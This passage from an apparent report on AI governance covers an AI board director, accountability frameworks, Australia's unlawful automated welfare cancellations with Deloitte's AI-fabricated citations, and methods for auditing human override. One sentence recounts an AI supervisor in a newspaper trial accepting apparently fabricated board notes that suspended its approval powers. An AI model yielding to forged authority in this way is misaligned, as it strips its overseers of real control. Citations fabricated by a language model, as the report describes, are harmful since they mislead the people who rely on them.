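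SKAI's opinions may matter more than its vote. If the other directors read them before voting, SKAI could influence all seven human votes, and a unanimous result would not show whether the directors had agreed independently or followed its advice. The fund also says that AI helped prepare recommendations for the board in 2025, but not whether SKAI wrote them. If SKAI did, the same system would both propose decisions and vote to ratify them. Fama and Jensen argued that organisations do better when different people propose and ratify decisions.

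Making an AI system a board observer is safer than giving it a vote, because observers normally have no vote and so every vote belongs to a person who can answer for it. Ospanov describes Aiden Insight, an AI system that International Holding Company, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, made a board observer, a post it created for the system. Aiden Insight follows discussions live and offers data and analysis. It could still influence the people who vote as much as SKAI does.

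### A named person and a way to check

Two frameworks from 2026 require a named person to answer for what a language model contributes. Fourie and colleagues wrote one of them, the CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency), for people who make public policy. Under the accountability principle, the named person cannot pass responsibility to the model. The transparency principle calls for fuller disclosure when a model contributes substance than when it only improves the language. In a delegation, the same-day clause counts as substance, even though it is only one sentence. In their own paper, Fourie and colleagues disclose that a language model drafted the first version of the summary table and helped with the final editing.

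Chaturvedi and colleagues propose a Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF). It has four layers, beginning with the model and ending with whoever deals with the consequences. They do not discuss board papers, but the building-supplies company could apply the framework like this:

| Layer | What it covers | The purchasing delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model and provenance | Which model produced the text, and what is known about it | The company records the model and version |
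| Application logic and guardrails | What the model draws on and what limits apply to it | The model receives the old procedure and marks every change |
| Human oversight and review | Who reviews the text and can overrule it | A named lawyer checks who can still stop a payment |
| Governance, audit and redress | Who holds which role, and what happens after a failure | The secretary keeps signed minutes and a list of current powers; the board reviews payments that nobody read |

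LAAF also requires "role clarity", meaning that every approval, override or change of settings can be traced to a named individual. The public record does not link SKAI's vote to a named individual, though the fund may keep a private record that does.

Chaturvedi and colleagues call for criteria that match the expected amount of review to what reviewers can handle. The invented company would only have had to compare 200 requests with 96.

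LAAF assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails with AI agents, which can finish an action before anyone reviews it. They suggest authorising actions in advance, limiting what an agent may do, and providing ways to undo its actions. The same-day clause creates the same problem even without an agent, since more than half the payments go out before anyone reviews them. The company could limit the amount paid each day without review, or wait two days before paying so that the manager has time to cancel.

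There is little direct evidence on how well any of this would work for generated resolutions. Chaturvedi and colleagues compared LAAF, a synthesis of earlier research, with 14 other frameworks, and no framework in the comparison reports validation in real use. They also found few studies that tested whether human oversight stops harmful outputs. SKAI's record shows how one system voted on a few dozen questions at most. It does not show how often a language model omits a deputy from a delegation, or how often directors notice.

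Both frameworks give reason to confirm a document's authority outside the document itself. Fourie and colleagues want people to check generated text against original sources, and LAAF calls for a separate record of who holds which role. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes a trial at the newspaper that year in which an AI shop manager flagged apparently fabricated board notes suspending its AI supervisor's approval powers, but the supervisor eventually accepted them. A professionally worded resolution never proved that a board had voted, and it is even weaker evidence now that anyone can generate one. An employee who receives a resolution suspending a manager's powers should ask the board's secretary for the signed minutes, using contact details that did not come with the document.

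## Australia's automated welfare penalties and the AI-assisted review of them

In April 2022 the Australian Parliament changed "must" to "may" in one section of its social security law, which let officials choose whether to cancel an unemployed person's payments. But the cancellation software stayed the same, and for more than two years it kept stopping payments without anyone making that choice. The government later hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system, and Deloitte's report cited books and articles that do not exist.

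### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Australians on unemployment payments usually have to complete tasks in return, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for missing them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework. Contractors called providers set most job seekers' tasks and report failures. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties.

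Job seekers start in a Green Zone and can move through a Warning Zone to a Penalty Zone as failures add up. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, described these stages in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* and *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (both 2025).

| Stage | Who decides | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Missed task in the Green or Warning Zone | The provider decides whether there was a valid reason and, if not, records a demerit | The job seeker has five business days to give a reason or get back in touch before a suspension starts |
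| Three demerits | The provider interviews the job seeker to check that the tasks are suitable | No financial penalty |
| Five demerits in six months | A Services Australia officer checks again; a job seeker who seems capable of the tasks enters the Penalty Zone | No financial penalty |
| Missed task in the Penalty Zone | A Services Australia officer decides whether there was a reasonable excuse | Immediate suspension, then the loss of one week's payment for a first failure, two weeks' for a second, and cancellation for a third |

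After a cancellation, the job seeker had to wait four weeks and apply again. The main payment was usually about A$715 to A$837 a fortnight, below the poverty line of about A$978 for a single adult, so few recipients would have had savings to cover the wait.

Suspensions were far more common than the other penalties. In 2023–24 providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people, 6,895 of whom also received financial penalties.

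Two steps in the Penalty Zone were automatic. The software suspended payments as soon as someone missed a task, before any officer had asked whether they had an excuse. It also cancelled payments as soon as an officer recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse. Automation was not unlawful in itself, because Australian law let DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, use computer programs to make social security decisions and treated those decisions as the secretary's own.

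### A choice that nobody made

Before April 2022, the law required an officer who found no reasonable excuse for a third failure to cancel the payment. Automating the cancellation therefore did not reduce the officer's discretion.

Under the amended law, the secretary "may" cancel a payment, so officials now had to consider a second question, whether cancellation was the right response to that person's failure. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. But officials kept answering only the first question, and the software cancelled the payment once they recorded the answer. The Ombudsman found these cancellations contrary to law.

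There were 985 of them between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives the number of people as 9,642, apparently because someone read the footnote number 2 after "964" as a digit.

DEWR could truthfully have said that a human officer considered each of these cases. The officer looked into the job seeker's excuse and recorded a finding, but did not consider whether to cancel the payment. The Ombudsman's guidance notes that Australian courts have not settled whether a person must make every discretionary decision. That question made no difference here, because the program did not take anyone's circumstances into account either.

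DEWR said it had planned no changes because the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, as the government's explanatory notes suggested. But Parliament had enacted a broad discretion, and the Ombudsman reasonably gave the words of the law more weight than the department's expectations.

The mistake got through partly because DEWR's policy team thought the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers did not consider the legal effect of the wording on automated cancellations.

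In April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, Services Australia staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". DEWR replied that the bill would support existing processes, not change them. The Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again, and no record of how it had satisfied itself.

### Tests that could not find the fault

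DEWR tested each software release against its business rules, the department's instructions for how the system should behave. Those rules still required cancellation, so the software could pass. Services Australia checked for decisions that the law did not support, but its staff assumed that automated cancellations were lawful. The cancellation step had matched Australian law until the law changed, unlike Colorado's welfare code, which was wrong from the start.

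A test case based on the statute could have exposed the problem. For example, a tester could have invented a job seeker who arrived in the afternoon for a morning appointment, and asked what an officer could do about a third failure. The new law allowed the officer to find that there was no excuse and still leave the payment unchanged, but the software did not offer that outcome.

External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. It did not announce the pause at the time, and it first briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November.

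The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, but thought the March draft gave it enough reason to act. He concluded that the department had chosen to leave the risk with job seekers. That criticism is fair, because a pause would have delayed some penalties, while each further cancellation could cost someone a month's income.

Two software faults kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. Fixing them created a third fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

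### The people behind the 985 cancellations

The Ombudsman's second report, from December 2025, found that 46 per cent of the people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled were First Nations people, who made up about 16 per cent of those using the providers' services. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

DEWR decided to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or about two-thirds. Services Australia had paid 604 of them a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445. If DEWR applied its test consistently, most of the cancellations would not have happened had someone considered the second question.

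The Ombudsman nevertheless found the scheme unfair. DEWR asked 361 people for more information before it would consider paying them, and only 54 replied. Some had lost their payments more than three years earlier and would have had to find old records to prove the effects of the government's mistake. They could also claim for further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, but this required a separate application, which nobody had made by December.

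Many of the provider reports that began the process were also wrong. Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024, and rejected 27 per cent of them, roughly 4,900, after an officer spoke to the job seeker. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement. These conversations prevented a penalty, but the software would already have suspended the payment.

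These conversations helped because job seekers could supply facts missing from the file. Between July and September 2024, officers found that 51 per cent of the people they assessed were not capable of doing the tasks their providers had set. In 60 per cent of those cases, the main reason for the finding was information the person had not disclosed before. But someone who finds it hard to explain an illness or a family crisis to a stranger on the telephone may not benefit.

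Services Australia's template letter for cancellations said only that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement, without explaining why the officer had rejected the excuse. The Ombudsman also saw a letter dated 7 February 2025 warning that another failure could lead to cancellation, although DEWR had stopped those cancellations seven months earlier.

### What the agencies have done since

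DEWR accepted every recommendation in the first report, and in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) it accepted those in the second that concerned the department. Services Australia did not accept a recommendation to review automatic suspensions and ideally give people in the Penalty Zone five days to respond before a suspension, saying that this was for DEWR to decide.

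In December 2025 the government announced A$44 million for the framework. Most of it was for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). In August 2026 DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until the necessary safeguards were in place. He expected the cancellations to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

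Two other powers returned on 26 October 2026, as DEWR confirms on its website. The department can again cancel payments when someone does not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to, and suspend payments when someone refuses suitable work. It also began inviting more people to claim compensation for incorrect cancellations.

Five organisations on DEWR's advisory group objected to the restart. In their joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they point out that the returning rules had led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year. One of the five, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. That figure is far above 964 because it covers other kinds of cancellation, which the Ombudsman's two reports did not examine in detail.

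The organisations also object that a promised safeguard is missing. The 2022 Act required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias in digital employment services. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years later, and was still considering the responses when it restarted the two powers.

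### Deloitte's review of the system

DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine whether the system worked as intended. The central question was whether the software's rules could be traced to law and policy, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. The contract was worth A$440,000, as reported in *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*.

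Deloitte concluded that the software's logic did not match the law's intent, that the system had become increasingly unstable, and that current practices risked unlawful outcomes. The firm could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

Deloitte says in the corrected version of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a shorter companion to the final report, that its work was advisory and did not follow Australian auditing and assurance standards. The word "assurance" in the title may therefore suggest a stricter exercise than the firm carried out. Deloitte also says it was not giving legal advice and had generally not verified its sources independently.

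According to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare advocacy group, the final report was dated 4 July 2025 but came out in August, about a week after the Ombudsman's first report. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, soon noticed that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), a Fortune article that gives the price in US dollars, describes how he alerted the media.

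On 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list of suspect references, which DEWR later released with other correspondence. Crawford had confirmed that two books attributed to her did not exist. The report cited one of them on five pages. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist.

Another reference gave the right author, journal and issue for a real article by Terry Carney, but the wrong title. Deloitte had cited it to support advice about designing software in modules. According to the journalist's enquiry, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare, so correcting the title would not have made it support that advice.

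The report also summarised a case that Deanna Amato had brought against the government over Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. Paoli says the report included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

### Who checked it before publication

In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released, Deloitte said DEWR had agreed to one use of generative AI, a set of tools based on ChatGPT that ran on the department's cloud account and helped to analyse the system's code. Deloitte said that near the end of the project its staff had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI system, to shorten an existing summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations.

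Asking a language model to complete a citation can lead it to make up missing details, which may explain the invented title for Carney's real article. Asking it to shorten the case summary carried a similar risk. Deloitte's staff gave the model a summary of the case, so a reviewer needed to check any quotation in the result against the judgment itself.

According to the letter, Deloitte had trained the whole team to check AI output against source materials, and someone reviewed the output before it went into the report. The review corrected some errors but missed others. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR's secretary and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts could both be true if the reviewer read the text without looking up the references.

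The released letters do not mention DEWR checking the references. The department had the final report for about a month before publishing it, and could have searched library catalogues for Crawford's supposed books in a few minutes. DEWR had some excuse, since it was paying for expert work and did not know that AI had completed the citations. But it put the report on its own website as independent evidence about a system that could stop people's income.

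DEWR and Deloitte also disagreed about what the firm had disclosed. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the nature and cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never told her department that AI was the cause. She asked the firm to correct its statement and to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the price. Deloitte agreed to repay the money.

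The Ombudsman checked his second report differently, by sending a draft to Services Australia, which returned a list of factual corrections. The draft said that capability assessments "overturned" 51 per cent of provider decisions. Services Australia explained that these assessments test whether a person can meet the requirements and do not reverse an earlier decision, and the published report describes the figure correctly. An agency might use its corrections to soften criticism, so it helps that the Ombudsman also published the list.

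### What the correction disclosed

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a fresh review, and the firm sent DEWR corrected documents on 26 September. DEWR published the new report on 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of the country, according to Region, a Canberra news site. Region counted more than a dozen errors that had been removed. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the report, described the changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. Deloitte's covering letter shows that the firm had also rewritten the Amato summary and edited the main text.

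The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used tools based on GPT-4o for the code analysis that DEWR had approved, according to *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*. Deloitte's letter listing the changes mentions no added disclosure about the AI tools used for the citations and the case summary, which caused the known errors. Someone who read only the GPT-4o disclosure could easily blame the code analysis for those errors.

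DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, even though Deloitte had fully reviewed it before an earlier replacement.

### What a reader can still rely on

Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings or recommendations. DEWR told the Ombudsman that the review's advice shared themes with his recommendations and with DEWR's own legal review, and has since continued to act on the review.

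The Ombudsman found that the 985 cancellations were unlawful by comparing the amended law with what officers and the software did, and the two agencies confirmed that they had not changed their processes. This finding does not depend on Deloitte, and readers can check the change from "must" to "may" in the statute.

Deloitte's arguments from academic writing are much weaker. A claim supported only by an invented book had no support when Deloitte published it, and a real book added later helps only if someone has read it and found that it supports the claim. The original version of Deloitte's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* cited one of the invented Crawford books as an example of the literature the team had reviewed. The corrected footnote lists real works, including Green's article on why human oversight of algorithms often fails. If the conclusions could stay the same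 while the sources changed, the literature probably had little influence on them.

The corrected Deloitte statement reports that about 194,670 people had payments suspended in the last quarter of 2024, "or on average, 48,667 per month". Deloitte seems to have divided by four, but a quarter has three months, so the average should be about 64,890. It made the same mistake with demerits. Neither error changes the finding that the software did not match the law, but both remained after a review that was supposed to find mistakes.

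The findings about the code are harder to judge. They rest on the software, DEWR's documents and interviews with its staff, so an invented law book does not undermine them directly. They also fit the faults that DEWR's staff had found since 2020. DEWR had little reason to accept criticism of its own system unless it thought the criticism was largely right.

But an AI tool also helped with the code analysis. In its September letter, Deloitte described the tool's output as going through its review process, which had missed errors. Rudge could recognise a false book title because he knew the field and its authors, but nobody outside the government can look up DEWR's code to check whether Deloitte described it correctly.

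DEWR could settle much of this doubt by having people who did not work on the review pick 60 of Deloitte's findings about individual rules at random and trace each by hand through the code, policy and law. If more than one finding in 20 were wrong, the chance of all 60 passing would be below 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

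## How organisations audit approval and override rights

An auditor examining an approval or override right has to establish whether the people meant to stop bad decisions could have stopped them, and how often they did. This differs from Deloitte's job in Australia, which was to find out whether welfare software followed the law. Auditors have few ready-made measures for examining these rights. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that technical researchers measure hallucination and bias in language models, but governance researchers do not measure human oversight or ways of correcting mistakes.

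### Tracing a decision to someone's authority

The easiest check starts with a finished decision and works backwards. The auditor identifies who approved it, finds the delegation that gave that person the power, and checks that it was in force on the day and covered this kind of decision. She then checks whether whoever issued the delegation had the power to do so, and repeats this for each earlier delegation until she reaches a statute or a board's signed minutes. Suppose the museum's funding agency ended 40 grants last year, and a deputy director signed three of the letters in July although her delegation had expired in June. The trace would reveal the expired delegation even if all three decisions were sensible.

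An audit that traces a decision to its approver can find no problem even when someone else overruled that person. The letters cancelling humanities grants were traced to the acting chairman, and only the emails showed that DOGE had overruled him. An auditor should therefore look for a case in which the approver refused and check what happened next.

When text is AI-generated, the auditor also needs to know who can change the model's standing instruction, a power that may be missing from a list of delegations.

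Auditors should test an escalation route with a live case, because a route can look complete on paper and still not reach anyone with the power to act. The auditor submits a case that meets the condition for escalation, preferably while the usual decision-maker is on leave. She records how long the case takes to reach someone who can stop the decision, and what happens to it in the meantime. At the building-supplies company, this test would have shown that nobody could act for the finance director.

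State auditors ran a similar test in New York City, where a law requires bias audits of hiring software. They called the city's 311 helpline with complaints about such software, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Test calls cannot show how many real applicants have a complaint without realising it. An escalation test has the same limit, because the auditor already knows that her case meets the condition for escalation.

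### Logs, edits and minutes

A good log records the source documents, the instruction, the drafts, the model version, every edit, and when each person opened each file. Such a log could show where the false job duties in Kémy Adé's refusal letter came from.

*Pramana* (2026), a proposal for checking claims made by AI agents, uses hiring as an example. To contest a decision, an applicant or auditor needs evidence of the claims the software generated about each candidate and the sources it used. If the software does not record these, an auditor has to reconstruct each candidate's score from logs.

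Logs give an incomplete record of how officers use and review AI-generated text. An officer may paste a file into a private chatbot account that her office does not record, and a log can show that she opened a document but not that she read it. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how carefully someone reviewed a draft, because a good draft needs few edits and a reviewer can make many changes to punctuation without correcting a false sentence.

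Auditors can use the time spent on an approval to rule out careful review more reliably than to prove it. A 15,000-word transcript takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute. If a caseworker had it open for four minutes, she did not read it all on screen, though she may have read a printed copy. Having it open for an hour wouldn't show that she read it, because she may have been doing something else.

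Average approval times can hide rushed approvals. If half of an office's approvals take two minutes and half take 38, the average is 20. It makes more sense to start with the quickest approvals and compare the time each took with the length of its file. This check becomes less reliable once staff learn that managers are monitoring approval times.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers replace with a different result. For prose, the organisation has to decide which edits count as overrides. Correcting a date counts if the correction changes the outcome, but fixing a spelling mistake does not.

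A very low rate can prove that reviewers are missing errors, provided someone knows roughly how many errors there are. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong and reviewers override a share *o*, they catch at most

*o* / *e*

of the errors, and they reach that maximum only if every override corrects one. Specialists in the Home Office's pilot withdrew 9 per cent of interview summaries. An office with that error rate and a 1 per cent override rate would catch at most 0.01 / 0.09, or about 11 per cent, of its errors. Of every 90 faulty outputs, at least 80 would get through.

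A high override rate proves much less, because reviewers also overturn correct outputs. If *q* is the share of overrides that were justified, reviewers catch *oq* / *e* of the errors. Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 outputs, 90 of them wrong, and every justified override produces the right result.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Mistakes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
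| Checks the file carefully | 100 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 9 | 91 | 172 |
| Fixes only glaring errors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |

The first two have the same override rate, but the second nearly doubles the number of mistakes. Los Angeles caseworkers rejected about three in ten chatbot suggestions whether the chatbot was good or bad, which suggests that this risk exists in practice.

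A falling override rate is also ambiguous, since the model may have improved or the reviewers may have given up. To tell which, the organisation needs *q* and *e*. It can estimate *q* by having someone re-examine a sample of overrides, but to estimate *e* it must also re-examine outputs that nobody overrode.

### Deciding cases again

In random re-decision, a second official takes a randomly chosen case and decides it again from the source documents, without seeing the generated text or the first result. This can catch omissions, which someone who only checks the sentences in a summary will not find.

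If a share *p* of decisions contains an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of cases contain an error, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. That chance depends far more on the number of cases checked than on their share of the total. The Home Office's experts checked 0.3 per cent of live summaries. That would be 300 summaries out of 100,000 but only three out of 1,000, and a sample of three would have just a 3 per cent chance of including an error.

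Finding one error is easier than measuring how common errors are. If auditors find 27 errors in 300 cases, their best estimate of the error rate is 9 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 13 per cent. Auditors may also miss errors in the cases they check. If a fault affects 1 per cent of cases, auditors who recognise every error have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one instance in 300 cases. If they notice only half the errors, that chance drops to 78 per cent.

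Comparing two readers' lists of errors can help auditors estimate how many errors both readers missed. Suppose one reader finds 20 errors in a batch of summaries, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors. If she also found half of all the errors, there are about 30, and the pair have found 25 of them. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, as omissions tend to be.

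Some disagreements aren't errors, so the auditor needs a baseline. If officials who review the same file independently disagree with each other in 12 per cent of cases, a 14 per cent rate of disagreement with the approved decisions is little evidence that the software caused errors. A 30 per cent rate would be hard to attribute to ordinary differences in judgement.

Re-decision is time-consuming, since 300 cases at two hours each take 600 hours. It also misses facts that never reached the file, such as the illnesses that Australian job seekers mentioned only when an officer phoned them.

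### Planting errors

An auditor can measure reviewers more directly by planting errors, because she knows about every one. She puts altered summaries into the ordinary queue and counts how many of the errors reviewers find. If caseworkers catch 26 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 65 per cent, with a plausible range of about 50 to 78. In an office where 9 per cent of summaries are faulty, caseworkers with that catch rate would miss about 32 faulty summaries in every 1,000 they review.

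An auditor can plant just one error in every hundred cases to avoid putting reviewers on their guard, as some of the laboratory experiments may have done. At that rate, she needs 4,000 cases to plant 40 errors. She also has to keep the altered cases from hurting anyone, for example by using closed files or by blocking any letter before it goes out. If staff know that such tests happen, they may check more carefully, which is welcome, but the result will then not show how carefully they would check without tests.

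The catch rate covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Misleading emphasis is harder to plant, and harder to spot, than an invented figure.

### What standards and governments require

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in effect since January 2025, are general rules for the profession. They do not prescribe these tests and are more relevant to who should run them. Auditors are presumed to lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous twelve months, so an official who wrote the museum software's instruction in autumn should not audit it in spring. The standards also require records good enough for another competent auditor to repeat the work and reach the same result.

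ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets it. It requires internal audits at planned intervals and assessments of a system's effects on people, and its list of controls includes event logs and defined responsibilities. A certificate is evidence that these processes exist, but it does not measure what share of errors the organisation's reviewers catch.

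US federal agencies have more specific duties under a memo from the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules just by adding a reviewer.

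Before using high-impact AI, an agency has to test it and write an impact assessment. If the supplier keeps the model secret, the agency can still test the model by querying it and examining the outputs. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see any comments and sign. Afterwards the agency has to monitor the system, train its operators, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". It must stop using AI that does not comply.

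An assessment of this kind can stop a bad system before it harms anyone. But it is a prediction, and the agency making it may already want the system. A Canadian department, for example, rated the effects of its visa software as moderate at most.

The memo allows exceptions. It presumes that AI is high-impact in areas such as benefits and immigration risk assessments, but an official can determine in writing that a particular use is not, because the output is not a principal basis for the decision. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each determination and waiver, as far as the law allows, so outsiders can see the justification. But the memo sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers should catch, and it gives the public no enforceable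 rights.

These practices have survived a change of president. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace them to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. That advocacy led to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and then to the memo that Vought's memo replaced.

### Public registers

Most federal agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses each year. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445, or about 12 per cent, as high-impact. Journalists and applicants can learn from such a register that a system exists, but not whether the agency classified it correctly. British asylum seekers, by contrast, do not learn that a tool summarises their interviews.

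An inventory of algorithmic tools can be incomplete. New York City's *LL35 Report 2025* (2026) lists six tools at the agency responsible for children's services and none at the Commission on Human Rights or the board that handles complaints about the police. According to City & State (2026), the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, so the absence of entries may mean that an agency has no such tools or that nobody there recognised one.

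### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum claims. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

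High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short to help the people affected. In Australia, the government asked some people for evidence more than three years after their payments had been unlawfully stopped.

Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the high-risk duties as having applied since 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

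When the duties do apply, an organisation could comply with much of Article 14 by giving a reviewer an override button and good training, without counting how many errors she catches. Some systems may also fall outside the high-risk rules. Unless its software profiles people, a provider can argue that the software poses no significant risk because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The supplier of a tool that summarises interviews might well argue this, but the argument would be weak if officials rarely looked beyond the summary.

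### New York's compulsory outside audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software used in hiring and promotion, and whether it applies depends on how much a person contributes to the decision. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The auditor must be independent of the employer.

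The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and the city's guidance says employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

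Employers still have reason to fear a bad audit. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone, so a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue. By contrast, the fines for ignoring Local Law 144 are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

These audits are useful evidence about outside audit because the law has been in force long enough for researchers to study how employers respond to it. However, they do not test whether recruiters override the software when they should.

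### How a human decision takes a tool outside the law

Under DCWP's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output in one of three ways: relying on it alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. The law therefore does not cover an employer who says that recruiters give the score the same weight as the interview. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process.

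A generated paragraph about each candidate may escape for another reason, because the rules refer to a "simplified output", as California's statute does.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, about 5 per cent, and notices from 13. The 373 employers with no audit report on record did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no tool covered by the law, decided that theirs was out of scope, or posted the audit where the investigators could not find it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a lawful absence from a breach, a situation the study calls null compliance.

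Override data could test an employer's claim that a person makes its hiring decisions. If recruiters advanced only two of the 500 candidates the software ranked lowest, and rejected hardly any of those it ranked highest, it would be hard to believe that the ranking was just one factor among several. The European court took a similar approach to SCHUFA's credit scores, looking at how banks used them. Applicants in New York cannot see such figures.

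Connecticut's law is broader in scope but less demanding. From October 2027, it will cover tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision and will require notices but not a bias audit, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies used software to track applicants, although the law does not always cover such software. Some employers overwrote their earlier results when they posted a new audit.

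*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, as 16 per cent of the reports did. Some of these audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which cannot show how the tool treats applicants.

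Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 / 150 = 0.3 and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

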